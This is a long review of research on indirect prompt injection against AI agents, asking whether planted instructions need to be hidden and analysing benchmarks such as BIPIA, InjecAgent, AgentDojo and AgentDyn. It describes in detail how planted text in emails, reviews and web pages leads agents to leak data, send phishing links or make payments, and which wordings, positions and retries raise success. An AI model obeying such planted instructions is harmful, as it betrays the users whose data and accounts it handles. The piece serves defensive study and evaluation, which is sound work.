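# Plain-text prompt injection: what agent benchmarks and red-teaming competitions show about the need to hide instructions

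## What does it mean to say that plain text suffices?

Plain-text prompt injection is an attack on AI agents that uses ordinary, readable text. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as an email account, a web browser or a file system. These tools return material that other people wrote, and the agent may follow instructions planted in it, against its user's interests. Attackers can hide these instructions from human readers. A common example is a CV with white text on a white page, which a recruiter doesn't notice but a screening model reads. But most successful attacks in the main benchmarks and public competitions used text that anyone viewing the content could read.

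Plain text may suffice for prompt injection, and hiding the instructions may matter little. But "suffices" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another. To tell them apart, we need to know something about how the attack works.

### How planted text reaches the model

An agent works in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one used by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software assembles a prompt from the developer's instructions, a description of the available tools and the user's request. The model processes the prompt as a sequence of tokens (numbers that stand for short pieces of text) and produces either a final answer to the user or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the software runs the tool, appends the tool output to the prompt and queries the model again. The tool output is the text or image that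 the tool returns, such as the body of an email. The cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model produces a final answer.

Suppose a user asks a model to summarize the morning's email. The model requests the inbox, the software adds the messages below the user's request, and the model picks its next action based on all the text so far. If one message contains an instruction to forward a file, that instruction is in the same stream of text as the user's request.

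Developers label each item in a prompt with a role, such as system, user or tool, to signal how much weight the model should give it. The model should use content labelled as tool output but never obey instructions in it. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained classifiers on the internal activations of several models to detect which role a model assigns to a passage. They found that the assigned role depended more on how the passage sounded than on its label. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where the model confused roles least and 70% where it confused them most. This measure of confusion does not depend on whether a person could have seen the text.

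In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares language models with databases. A database can keep commands and data apart, so a well-built website never executes what a visitor types into a form. A language model only predicts the next token, and in his view it has no built-in distinction between the two. Training and labelling try to impose one, which can lower the odds of an attack, but he thinks a complete fix may never come. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a widely used benchmark, starts from the same premise that models lack this distinction.

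In indirect prompt injection, instructions planted in outside content steer a model that reads it. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the concept in *Not what you've signed up for*. The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, when the usual attacker was a user typing instructions to override the developer's. Greshake and colleagues instead considered an attacker who never touches the system and only writes text that it will later read. The attacker might leave the text on a web page, email it, or trick a user into pasting it. The researchers demonstrated attacks on mock applications with search, email and memory tools, and on Bing Chat, then Microsoft's search assistant.

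For Bing Chat, they put the instructions in HTML comments, which a browser does not display, so some of the earliest demonstrations used hidden text. But their concept does not require hiding the text, which they list separately as a way to make an injection stealthier.

### Payload and carrier

The term "hidden prompt", used loosely, conflates an injection's payload with its carrier. The payload is the wording of the planted instruction. The carrier is the place and form in which it arrives, such as a review, a page comment, or a run of invisible characters. An attacker can send the same payload in a carrier that people see or in one that they don't, and researchers can measure what hiding contributes only if they separate the two.

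*The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh, 2026) uses a finer division, with seven components. It lists concealment separately and uses "carrier" only for the innocent-looking host document. Under this division, the CV is the carrier and the white-on-white rendering is the concealment. The broader sense of "carrier" is simpler when the only question is whether a person could see the text.

Instructions can be hidden in three broad ways. The first is to put them in response headers, comments or metadata, which software reads but a browser does not display. The second is to put them in the body of a page but style them so that nobody sees them, by making the text tiny, matching it to the background colour, or placing it off screen or underneath another element. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes these two methods in a survey of 1.2 billion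 web addresses, and reports that most of the injected text was hidden by one or the other. The third way is to use invisible characters, which almost no font displays but several leading models process as ordinary text, as *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) describes.

Some cases do not fit these classes neatly. *SoK* (2026) excludes background-coloured text from its taxonomy as a matter of rendering, but includes invisible characters among its attack techniques. This seems reasonable, because recolouring a sentence leaves its characters unchanged, whereas invisible characters change the string that the model receives. With invisible characters, therefore, payload and carrier are not fully independent. McHugh also points out that attackers hide things from automated filters as well as from people. An encoded payload can be in full view on a page but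 look like gibberish, so it is neither plain text nor a hidden carrier.

A user who has delegated reading to an agent will probably never see a planted sentence halfway down a long product page, even though it is in plain text. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, a report on a large public competition, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) note that users tend to look only at the agent's final reply. They use "concealment" to mean that an attack leaves no trace in that reply, not that the planted text is hidden.

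### Four steps to a successful attack

For planted text to do harm, four things have to happen in order:

1. Someone places the text where an agent might read it, and it stays there. No moderator, filter or site owner removes it.
2. The text reaches the model. The agent has to open the page or retrieve the message, and the text has to survive conversion into the page representation, meaning the form in which the model receives a page: extracted text, HTML, an accessibility snapshot (a structured outline made for assistive software) or a screenshot.
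3. The model follows the instruction.
4. The action completes. No permission limit, confirmation request or watchful user stops it.

Each event presupposes the one before it, so the chance of success is a product of conditional probabilities, where the vertical bar means "given that":

P(success) = P(placed) × P(reached | placed) × P(followed | reached) × P(completed | followed)

The identity holds for any attack, but its factors depend on the payload and the carrier, so a figure measured with one payload does not carry over to another. For example, a moderator may immediately delete an instruction that is blunt enough for a model to follow.

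*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark, illustrates how the product works. In its data-theft cases, the agent has to make two tool calls, one to fetch the user's private data and another to send it to the attacker. An agent built on GPT-4 fetched the data in 32.7% of valid cases, and after fetching it, sent it 97.7% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives the 31.9% that the paper reports for such attacks. The rates match the last two steps only approximately, because the test had no safeguard that could block the sending call. The 97.7% measures how often the agent carried on, and is little evidence of whether a safeguard would have stopped it.

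Zhan and colleagues assume that the agent has called the right tool and received the planted text, which sets P(placed) and P(reached | placed) to 1 in the formula. If the agent had opened the planted text in only one session out of ten, the overall rate would have dropped to about 3%, with the same model and payload.

Most benchmarks make some version of this assumption. Debenedetti and colleagues put the planted text where the agent will read it while making the tool calls needed for the user's task. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, attackers wrote text for a marked slot in a conversation the organisers had prepared, and they could read the whole conversation first. Dziemian and colleagues therefore present their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are in a single turn, not as real-world attack frequencies. The figure usually reported, the attack success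 rate, is the share of attempts or test cases in which the attacker achieves the goal. It generally covers only whether the agent follows the planted instructions and completes the attacker's task.

A few tests measure separately whether the attacker's instruction diverts the agent at any point and whether the agent finishes the attacker's task. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for web agents, has a success rate for each, as defined in *Meta-SecAlign* (2025). *WASP* also criticizes existing tests for using unrealistic scenarios, giving the attacker too much power or looking at single steps in isolation.

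Holding the early steps fixed isolates the model's behaviour and makes a test easy to repeat, but it can also greatly overstate the danger. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) searched 11 standard document collections with natural queries and found that planted text never came up unless someone had tuned it for retrieval. This finding applies to systems that search a large collection for the closest matches, and much less to an agent whose user sends it to a particular page. Chang and colleagues also show that a determined attacker can get planted text retrieved.

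David C would concentrate the defence at the other end of the chain, on completion. Nobody can rule out that a model will follow a planted instruction, so he advises developers to limit what the system can do. He passes on a rule of thumb that a model processing text from an outside party should have no more privileges than that party.

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) divides attacks differently, into seven stages, from the injection itself through persistence and spread to the attacker's final objective. Of the 36 studies and incidents it examined, at least 21 passed through four or more stages. This scheme gives more detail than the four steps about what happens after a model has followed an instruction, but less about what happens before, and much of the case for hiding instructions concerns that earlier part of an attack.

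Hiding an instruction should help with placement, because moderators are more likely to delete text they can see. It may also help with completion if a user is watching the agent work. But hiding can keep the text from reaching the model, as when an agent reads a page through screenshots and the instruction is in an HTML comment. It is hard to predict from first principles whether hiding an instruction makes a model more or less likely to follow it.

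### Three readings of the claim

At its weakest, "plain text suffices" is an existence claim that some plain-text attacks succeed. A single reproducible success establishes it for a given agent, and a benchmark that puts the text directly into a tool output is good evidence that models follow readable instructions. But the claim could still be true if hiding the instructions made an attack ten times as effective.

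A stronger reading is that plain-text attacks succeed as often as hidden ones. Testing this requires keeping the payload, model and task fixed and changing only whether the text is hidden. Counting successful attacks is not enough, because the count also depends on how often each method was tried. Suppose, with invented figures, that competitors make 900 plain-text attempts, of which 45 succeed, and 100 hidden-text attempts, of which 10 succeed. More than four in five successful attacks are plain text, although hidden text succeeded twice as often (10% against 5%). Even these rates would mislead if the more skilled competitors preferred hidden text.

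The strongest reading is redundancy, meaning that hiding the instructions adds nothing in practice. This concerns the whole product, in places where people can notice a planted sentence and remove it. Showing redundancy would require data on how long visible and hidden text last on real sites, how often agents load each kind, and how often users step in before an action completes. Parity in how often models follow the text would not settle it, since moderators might find one kind much sooner than the other. Redundancy could also hold without parity, if hidden text escaped moderators more often but reached models less often and the two effects roughly cancelled. A benchmark that starts with the text already in the tool output provides no information on either possibility.

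## What did the first benchmarks, BIPIA and InjecAgent, find?

BIPIA and InjecAgent, the earliest benchmarks for indirect prompt injection, both give the model injected instructions as readable text, so neither can measure the effect of hiding them. The models they tested and the success rates they reported are long out of date. The more useful result is how much those rates changed when only the wording or position of an instruction changed.

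### BIPIA: instructions in documents

Yi, Xie and colleagues introduced BIPIA in December 2023 in *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models*, and a revised version of the paper appeared at KDD, a data-mining conference, in 2025. The benchmark simulates five applications. In four of them, the model answers questions about emails, news pages or tables, or summarizes news articles. In the fifth, it fixes a user's code with the help of an answer from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers. The software puts the user's request and the outside content into one prompt, and the model, which has no tools to call, writes a reply.

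Some of the planted instructions tell the model to do a task unrelated to the user's request. Others leave the user's task in place but spoil the answer, for example by having the model write it in a cipher or a rare language. Others have a specific aim, such as advertising, fraud or misinformation. In the code task, the attacker wants the corrected program to include malicious code that spies on the user or disrupts the machine. The test set contains 75 instructions for the text tasks and 50 for the code task. The researchers inserted each one at the start, middle and end of every sample document, which gave 86,250 test prompts.

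The planted instruction is an ordinary sentence, and the ciphers and encodings on this list apply only to the model's reply. In the paper's example, a news story about rugby ends with a request to advertise fake antivirus software, and GPT-4 adds the advertisement to its summary. Anyone who read to the end of the story would see the request. BIPIA also inserts its text directly into the prompt, with no rendered page in between, so a person sees the same text that the software reads.

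All 25 models followed some of the instructions. On average, an attack succeeded in 11.8% of prompts. The rate was 17.4% for GPT-4 and 18.7% for Llama2-Chat-70B, the most vulnerable model overall. GPT-4 complied in 2.6% of the email prompts and 52.8% of the code prompts, although Yi and colleagues caution that the code attacks differ too much from the text attacks for a direct comparison. Later versions of the paper report an overall rate of 31.0% for GPT-4, using a newer snapshot of the model and allowing longer outputs. Since both changed at once, it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the increase.

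Yi and colleagues also examined the effect of position in four models. Instructions at the end of the document succeeded most often, followed by those at the start and then those in the middle. The researchers suggest that training examples usually put the instruction last, so models learn to give the last lines more weight. Across all models, attacks succeeded in 19.7% of summarization prompts, against 6% to 8% in the three question-answering tasks. This fits their explanation, because nothing follows the article in the summarization task, so an instruction at its end is the last thing in the prompt, whereas in the question-answering tasks the user's question comes after the document. The tasks differ in other ways, so this is only suggestive, but an attacker may still gain a good deal just by choosing where to put a visible sentence.

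BIPIA measures answers rather than actions. An attack that slips an advertisement into a summary does its harm in the answer itself. If the goal is to damage a computer, BIPIA counts the attack as a success as soon as the malicious code appears in the reply, though the user would still have to run it. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about the last of the four steps, whether the action completes, and none about agents that can act without asking.

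### Why models comply, according to BIPIA

The first version of the paper offers one explanation, that models cannot tell outside content from instructions. The 2025 version adds a second, that models are not aware that they should not carry out instructions in that content. These failings are different, because a model might identify a sentence as coming from a web page and still obey it. Both would apply to hidden text as much as to visible text.

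In tests by Yi and colleagues on GPT-3.5, marking the edges of the outside content with a row of symbols lowered the attack success rate from 16.9% to 10.8%. Moving the content into an earlier turn of the conversation, away from the user's request, lowered it to 7.7%. If models failed only because they could not recognise the boundary, marking it clearly might have helped more than it did, although a model may also fail to understand what the symbols mean.

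Training worked much better. The researchers added special markers around the outside content and fine-tuned Vicuna-13B, a small open model, on examples in which the correct reply ignored the planted instruction. The attack success rate fell from 12.9% to as little as 0.3% on types of attack that were not in the training data. This training teaches a model both where the outside content begins and not to obey it, so the result doesn't favor one of the two explanations over the other. The test also used a fixed set of instructions, with no attacker trying to get around the training.

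Yi and colleagues also reported that more capable models were more vulnerable, presumably because they are better at following instructions of any kind. The correlation between a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers, and its attack success rate was 0.52, which is moderate and would account for only about a quarter of the variation between models. But *INFUSE* (2026), a much newer benchmark for agents, finds no consistent trend in robustness with either a model's capability or its age. Its attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5 and 8.4% of the time against the smaller GPT-5-Nano, which fits the older pattern, but only 12.6% of the time against the newer GPT-5.4.

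### InjecAgent: instructions in tool outputs

InjecAgent, from 2024, tested actions rather than answers. Zhan and colleagues took a published collection of 330 simulated tools and picked the 17 that return content an outsider could alter, such as product reviews, shared notes and emails. They paired each of these user tools with 62 attacker instructions, each calling for a different harmful tool, which gave 1,054 test cases. Thirty of the instructions call for direct harm, such as transferring money or unlocking a door, and 32 call for stealing private data.

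In one case, a user asks a health app whether a certain dentist has good reviews. The tool returns a single review with a normal-looking name and rating, but its text is an instruction to book an appointment with a doctor. The attack succeeds if the agent's next step is to call the booking tool, and fails if the agent replies to the user without booking anything. The data-theft cases need a second call to send the data, so GPT-4 makes up a plausible result for the first call.

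The injected text is in plain view, so other patients browsing the reviews would see one that gives orders instead of an opinion, and somebody might report it. To estimate how hard such text would be to plant, Zhan and colleagues had GPT-4 sort the 17 user tools by difficulty. It rated four as easy for an attacker to reach, such as public product reviews, and seven as hard, such as notes shared among a few people. These ratings don't affect the success rate, which counts a planted note the same as a planted review.

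InjecAgent tested 30 agents. Most of them used ReAct, a prompt format in which the model writes a thought and then an action, and the software adds the tool's result to the same text. The ReAct prompt also included an instruction not to use tools in ways that could harm the user. Even so, the attack succeeded against ReAct-prompted GPT-4 in 24% of cases.

### The effect of one added sentence

Zhan and colleagues then ran all 1,054 cases again with one change. In front of each planted instruction they put the same fixed sentence, which insists that the instruction takes priority. The success rate against ReAct-prompted GPT-4 nearly doubled, to 47%. Results for some of the other agents varied a great deal:

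| Agent | Instruction alone (%) | With the reinforcing sentence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, ReAct | 23.6 | 47.0 |
| GPT-3.5, ReAct | 23.7 | 39.8 |
| Mistral-7B, ReAct | 16.7 | 53.5 |
| Llama2-70B, ReAct | 86.9 | 88.2 |
| Claude-2, ReAct | 11.4 | 3.4 |
| GPT-4, built-in tool calling | 6.6 | 7.1 |

The denominator is the number of valid outputs, which excludes replies that broke the required format or made no sense. This hardly affects GPT-4's rate, since almost all its outputs were valid.

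The success rate doubled when only the payload's wording changed. The review was in the same field of the same tool output, was just as visible, and asked for the same action, but the attack succeeded in about 250 more of the 1,054 cases. In the data-theft cases, nearly all of the gain came at the first step. GPT-4 retrieved the private data in 61.0% of cases instead of 32.7%, and it then sent the data in about 98% of those cases under both wordings. So the extra sentence mainly affected whether the agent started to obey.

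If a study finds that hidden instructions succeed more often than visible ones by a similar margin, differences in wording could explain the whole gap unless the study used the same payload for both.

The carrier still makes a difference, though. When Zhan and colleagues analysed which cases succeeded, the user's side of the case (the tool, the request and the field containing the planted text) was more strongly associated with the outcome than the attacker's instruction was. Attacks worked better in fields that can hold almost any text, such as the body of a tweet, than in narrow ones, such as the name of a calendar event. The researchers suggest that this is probably because an instruction blends in more easily where anything might appear. Both kinds of field are visible carriers, and the difference between them has to do with what text normally appears there. Because each user case combines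 several features, the benchmark cannot show how much of the difference is due to the field itself.

The reinforcing sentence did not double the success rate for every agent. The first and last rows of the table show the same version of GPT-4, but the last uses OpenAI's built-in tool calling, for which the company had fine-tuned the model, instead of ReAct. With tool calling, the success rate was far lower even without the reinforcing sentence, and adding it made almost no difference. For Claude-2, adding the sentence lowered the success rate. Part of that drop arises because the rate is a share of valid outputs, which Claude-2 gave in 60% of cases without the sentence and 95% with it. But across all 1,054 cases the rate still fell by about half, from 6.8% to 3.2%.

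Zhan and colleagues suggest that a forceful reinforcing sentence makes the model more likely to obey, but also more likely to notice that something is wrong. To check, they counted replies containing words such as "privacy" or "permission", a crude sign that the agent had spotted a risk. The count rose in all the agents they compared when the sentence was added, and Claude-2's was notably high.

### What InjecAgent leaves out

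InjecAgent assumes the first tool call has been made and tests only how the model responds to a single simulated output, so it does not test planning. GPT-3.5 wrote the thought that precedes that call, and it is the same for every agent. The agent also sees only the tools that the case requires, so the harmful tool is one of very few options. In real use, an agent might have dozens of tools and be halfway through a long task when it reads the planted text.

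InjecAgent's planted text is also unusually bare. The instruction fills the whole field, whereas in BIPIA a genuine email or article surrounds it. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker might mix the instruction with an actual review, and that they did not test the effect. The extra text could help the attack by making the instruction less conspicuous, or hurt it by distracting the agent from the instruction. They also rewrote the roughly 30% of attacker instructions that lacked details the tool required, so that an agent's failure to carry them out would reflect resistance rather than missing information. That is sensible for a benchmark, but real attackers will sometimes get such details wrong.

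### How the results changed with newer models

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) repeated the InjecAgent test on four models and found that adding the reinforcing sentence made the attack less effective on some of them, including GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B. Claude-2 had shown a similar pattern in the original test. The paper hypothesizes that developers have trained recent models to ignore such openly malicious language. AgentDojo also compared several wordings and provides further evidence that the choice of payload matters.

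The same paper points out that some of the planted instructions in the test cases look harmless in the context of the user's request, so it is unclear whether an agent that follows them has done anything wrong. A success rate that includes these cases overstates the danger somewhat, and a defence that lets them through may look weaker than it is.

*IterInject* (2026) tested four recent models with InjecAgent's original prompts and found overall success rates near zero. These prompts are static attacks, whose wording stays the same whatever the model does. An adaptive attack, which revises the wording in response to the model's behaviour, succeeded between 33% and 90% of the time on the same benchmark. Zhan and colleagues had warned in 2024 that developers could easily filter out a fixed sentence. A model's near-zero score on the old prompts is therefore weak evidence that it would resist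 new ones.

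## What does AgentDojo show about text in tool outputs?

AgentDojo shows that readable text in an email, a file or a web page could make some of the strongest agents of 2024 follow an attacker's instructions. Its standard attack succeeded against GPT-4o in nearly half of the test cases. Agents in AgentDojo pick their own tools and work through a whole task, unlike those in InjecAgent. All the planted text is readable, as in the earlier benchmarks, so AgentDojo cannot measure how much hiding it would help an attacker.

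### Four simulated workplaces

Debenedetti and colleagues simulated an office (with email, a calendar and cloud storage), a Slack team chat, a travel agency and an online bank. The agent uses tools to read and change the data in each environment, such as the messages in an inbox or the payments from an account. The four environments have 74 tools in total. The agent sees the documentation for every tool in its environment and has to work out which ones it needs. Some tasks take as many as 18 tool calls.

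The user tasks are ordinary requests, such as paying a bill or booking a hotel. The attacker tasks range from sending a harmless email to stealing a login code. The benchmark pairs every user task with every attacker task in the same environment:

| Environment | User tasks | Attacker tasks | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
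| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The benchmark has since grown to more than 900 combinations in its current version, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026).

AgentDojo's stored data contains marked slots where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email. The software plants text in the slots that the agent is expected to read during its task. Ordinary content usually surrounds the planted text, as in BIPIA.

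When the agent stops, one short program checks whether it completed the user's task, and another checks whether it achieved the attacker's goal. Debenedetti and colleagues used fixed programs rather than a language model for these checks because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the model judging it.

### One case from request to check

In one Slack case, a user asks the agent to invite Dora to the team's workspace and says her email address is on her website. The attacker wants the agent to send a phishing link to Alice, a colleague.

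The agent first has to infer that it needs to open the website. The tool returns a line or two of plain text identifying the page as Dora's personal site and giving her address, followed by the attacker's text. The agent might then invite Dora and finish, send Alice the link, or do both. Afterwards, one program checks whether Dora is among the members, and the other checks whether Alice was sent a message containing the link. An agent that says it will send the link but doesn't has not met the attacker's goal.

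AgentDojo reports three measures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes with no planted text. Utility under attack is the share of cases with planted text in which the agent completes the user's task and does nothing for the attacker. The targeted attack success rate is the ordinary attack success rate, the share of all these cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. An agent that invites Dora and also sends the link counts as a success for the attacker and a failure on utility under attack. An agent that gets confused and gives up counts toward neither of the last two measures, so they need not add up to 100%.

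### The results in 2024

The standard attack is a message that poses as a note from the user and asks the agent to do the attacker's task first. The results for six of the ten models were as follows:

| Model | Benign utility (%) | Utility under attack (%) | Targeted attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.0 | 50.1 | 47.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.2 | 51.2 | 33.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 63.4 | 54.1 | 28.6 |
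| Claude 3 Opus | 66.6 | 52.5 | 11.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 33.9 | 34.7 | 8.4 |
| Command R+ | 25.4 | 25.1 | 1.0 |

More capable models tended to be easier to attack. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that weak models often fail to carry out the attacker's task even when the injection works. Command R+ completed only a quarter of its users' tasks, so it would probably have failed at most of the attacker's too. But capability can't be the whole explanation, because Claude 3 Opus was nearly as useful as GPT-4o, yet the attack succeeded only about a quarter as often against Claude 3 Opus.

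The paper's introduction gives a much lower success rate of less than 25% for attacks against the best agents. It also puts the best benign utility below 66%, which doesn't match the 69.0% and 78.2% in the results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out after the first version of the paper, so the introduction probably describes older results that the researchers didn't update. For GPT-4o, the full results and a separate test of the attack's wording both give a success rate of roughly 46% to 48%, which is the better figure to use.

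Success rates varied widely around this average. In the Slack suite, the attack succeeded against GPT-4o 92% of the time. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that this is because the attacker controls much of what the tools return there, as with Dora's short web page. The Slack suite has one-sixth of the cases, but at that rate it accounts for nearly a third of the roughly 300 successes. The average for the other three suites is about 39%.

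At the other extreme, one travel goal had a 0% success rate. The attacker wanted the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal information to an outsider. GPT-4o often did one of these but never both, so the attack counted as a failure even when the agent did some harm, such as booking an unwanted hotel.

### The effects of wording, names and position

Debenedetti and colleagues tried four payloads against GPT-4o, using the same slots and attacker goals for each. A bare to-do note succeeded in 3.7% of cases, an instruction to ignore earlier instructions in 5.4%, and InjecAgent's wording, which had doubled the success rate against GPT-4 in its own benchmark, in 5.7%. The standard message succeeded in 47.7%. (The detailed results list 57.7% for this message, which is almost certainly a misprint, because picking the best of the four payloads for each task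 gave 57.55%, and that figure can't be lower than the rate for any single payload.) Wording alone therefore changed the success rate by a factor of 13, although a person could read all four versions equally easily.

The standard message also addresses the model by name and is signed with the user's name. The attack succeeded 47.7% of the time with both names and 45.8% with neither, a difference within the margin of error of about four points. Wrong names roughly halved the rate, to 23.2% when the message was signed with the wrong user's name and 23.7% when it addressed GPT-4o as Claude. This seems to fit Ye and colleagues' finding that models judge where a passage comes from largely by how it sounds, since a message with a wrong name sounds less like the user.

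Injected text near the end of a tool output worked best, with an average success rate of up to 70%. This matches BIPIA's result, but the evidence is weaker because each of AgentDojo's injection slots has a fixed position. A slot near the end may belong to a short page like Dora's, where the attacker also supplies most of the text, so it is unclear how much of the 70% is due to position.

In these experiments, the researchers varied the model, the attacker's goal, the wording and the names, and measured the effect of position, but they did not vary whether the injection was hidden. AgentDojo's web pages are mostly plain text, with no separate rendered version for the user to view, so they contain nothing that the software can read but the user can't. The 47.7% is a success rate for plain-text injection, and the benchmark has no rate for hidden instructions to compare it with.

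### Why the tool filter works for any carrier

The researchers then added four defences to GPT-4o and repeated the attack. Three of them depend on how a model or classifier reads the text:

- Delimiters mark the start and end of each tool output, and the prompt tells the model to ignore instructions between them. Utility under attack rose a little, from 50.0% to 55.6%.
- A detector, which is a small classifier, checks each output and stops the agent if it finds an injection. The attack success rate fell to about 8%, but there were so many false alarms that utility under attack fell to 21.1%.
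- Repeating the user's request after every tool call reduced the attack success rate to 27.8%. It also raised benign utility to 85.5%, presumably by keeping the agent's attention on the task. Debenedetti and colleagues doubt that this defence would hold up against an attacker who knew about it.

The fourth defence, the tool filter, reduced the attack success rate to 7.5% with no loss of utility under attack. Before the agent reads any outside content, the model lists the tools needed for the user's request, and the software removes the rest. If the request is to summarize some emails, the agent can still read email but can't send it.

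The filter doesn't examine the planted text. An agent with no tool for sending email can't forward a password, whether the instruction was in visible text or invisible characters. In terms of the four steps, the model may still follow the instruction, but it can't complete the action.

The filter can't block an attack that uses the same tools as the user's task, which happens in 17% of cases. If the filter blocked every other case, and the attack succeeded in the remaining 17% at GPT-4o's usual rate of 47.7%, the overall rate would be about 8.1%. The measured rate was 7.5%, which suggests that the filter stopped nearly every attack it could and had little effect on the rest. The filter also can't stop an attack that only changes the agent's answer, such as one that makes it recommend a particular hotel. A planted instruction could also tell the agent to wait for a later task that comes with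 the right tools, which AgentDojo didn't test.

### AgentDyn: tasks that the agent cannot plan in advance

The filter also requires the model to know at the start which tools it will need. This suits AgentDojo, where only 6 of the 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way, according to *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026). In the AgentDyn benchmark, which has a similar design, every task requires such a change. It has 560 cases in three suites: 180 for shopping, 180 for managing GitHub repositories and 200 for everyday errands. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as AgentDojo's.

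Each task also includes a helpful instruction from a third party. A shop might ask the agent to verify the account with a code it has just emailed. An agent that ignores all instructions in tool outputs can't complete the purchase, so a defence can no longer score well just by blocking everything that looks like a command.

Most of the defences did badly under these conditions. The tool filter cut the share of user tasks that GPT-4o completed without an attack from 53.3% to 8.3%, because it removed tools that seemed unnecessary at first. It also cut the attack success rate from 37.8% to 4.2%, partly, perhaps, because the agent got so little done. With the same kind of detector that AgentDojo tested, GPT-4o completed none of the user tasks. Repeating the user's request preserved utility but reduced the attack success rate only to 31.2%.

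Li and colleagues also object to where AgentDojo puts its text. On Dora's website, the planted instruction is part of the main text, as if Dora had written it, and she has no reason to attack her own visitors. AgentDyn's web pages are in HTML, and the planted text goes in an advertising block, since outsiders can buy advertising space. That placement is more realistic, but the text is still visible. GPT-4o's 37.8% on AgentDyn is lower than its 47.7% on AgentDojo, but the tasks, tools and page formats also differ, so the new placement may explain little of the drop. Li and colleagues also told the agents to finish every task without asking the user for confirmation, which removed a safeguard that might have stopped an attack at the last step.

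### Scores for later models

AgentDojo's standard attack now rarely works on the leading models. On AgentDyn, it succeeded in 5.0% of cases against GPT-5.1, 0.9% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.4% against GPT-5-mini. Li and colleagues think developers have probably trained newer models on this well-known message. If so, the low rates are weaker evidence that the models resist other injections, and the same limitation applies to results from InjecAgent's old prompts.

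A test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, supports this worry. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, describes AgentDojo runs on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted existing attacks much better than its predecessor. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time in the Workspace suite. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks against this model using some of the user tasks and tested them on others. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three suites.

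CAISI also found that testing an attack only once can understate the risk. Across five attacker tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% on the first attempt to 80% after 25 attempts. Many real attackers can easily try again, for example by sending another email.

Defences can look stronger than they are for the same reason. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five models and found that fixed attacks often greatly overstate how much a defence protects. In some cases the model itself resists the attack. The standard attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so almost any defence added to that model would appear to work.

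The attack success rate also depended on the user's request. Against GPT-4o-mini with no defence, the standard attack succeeded in 87.5% of cases where the user let outside content determine the agent's actions, for example by asking it to do everything on an online to-do list. For more specific requests, the rate was between 43% and 64%. A user who asks an agent to complete a to-do list wants it to follow the instructions it finds there, so a planted instruction is harder to recognize as out of place.

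Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, ran AgentDojo on models available in September 2026. They planted a bare instruction with no persuasive wording around it. Some of the instructions asked for AgentDojo's original attacker goals, such as changing the user's password. Others asked for something close to the user's own task but wrong, such as scheduling the right payment for the wrong day. The last two columns give the share of injection points at which at least one of three different instructions worked:

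| Model | Original goals, one try (%) | Original goals, three tries (%) | Goals close to the user's task, three tries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8 | 2.3 | 32.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.2 | 5.9 | 32.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.7 | 4.4 | 27.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 16.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.0 | 1.5 | 10.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 7.5 |

Comparing the first column with GPT-4o's 47.7% could overstate the progress since 2024, because that figure came from a persuasive message. The nearest equivalent from 2024 is the bare to-do note, which succeeded against GPT-4o only 3.7% of the time. The denominators also differ, because Gong and colleagues count only the slots that the agent reached in a run without an attack. Models have probably improved a good deal since 2024, but this comparison can't show how much.

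AgentDojo's original attack goals may also have become so easy to resist that they no longer separate the best models. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 are less than a point apart after three tries. On a different benchmark, which allowed up to 15 attempts per attack, the attack success rate was 20.0% against Sol and 2.0% against Opus 5, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

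The last column shows that plain text in the same slots still works fairly often when the attacker asks for something that resembles the user's task. The success criteria differ because AgentDojo's checks inspect the final state of the environment, while for the closer goals Gong and colleagues mostly checked whether the agent made a particular tool call. Some of the resulting errors would be minor. Even so, the attack success rate for GPT-5.6 Sol rises from 2.3% to 32.4% with no change in how visible the text is.

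## What happens when the text is on a page the agent browses?

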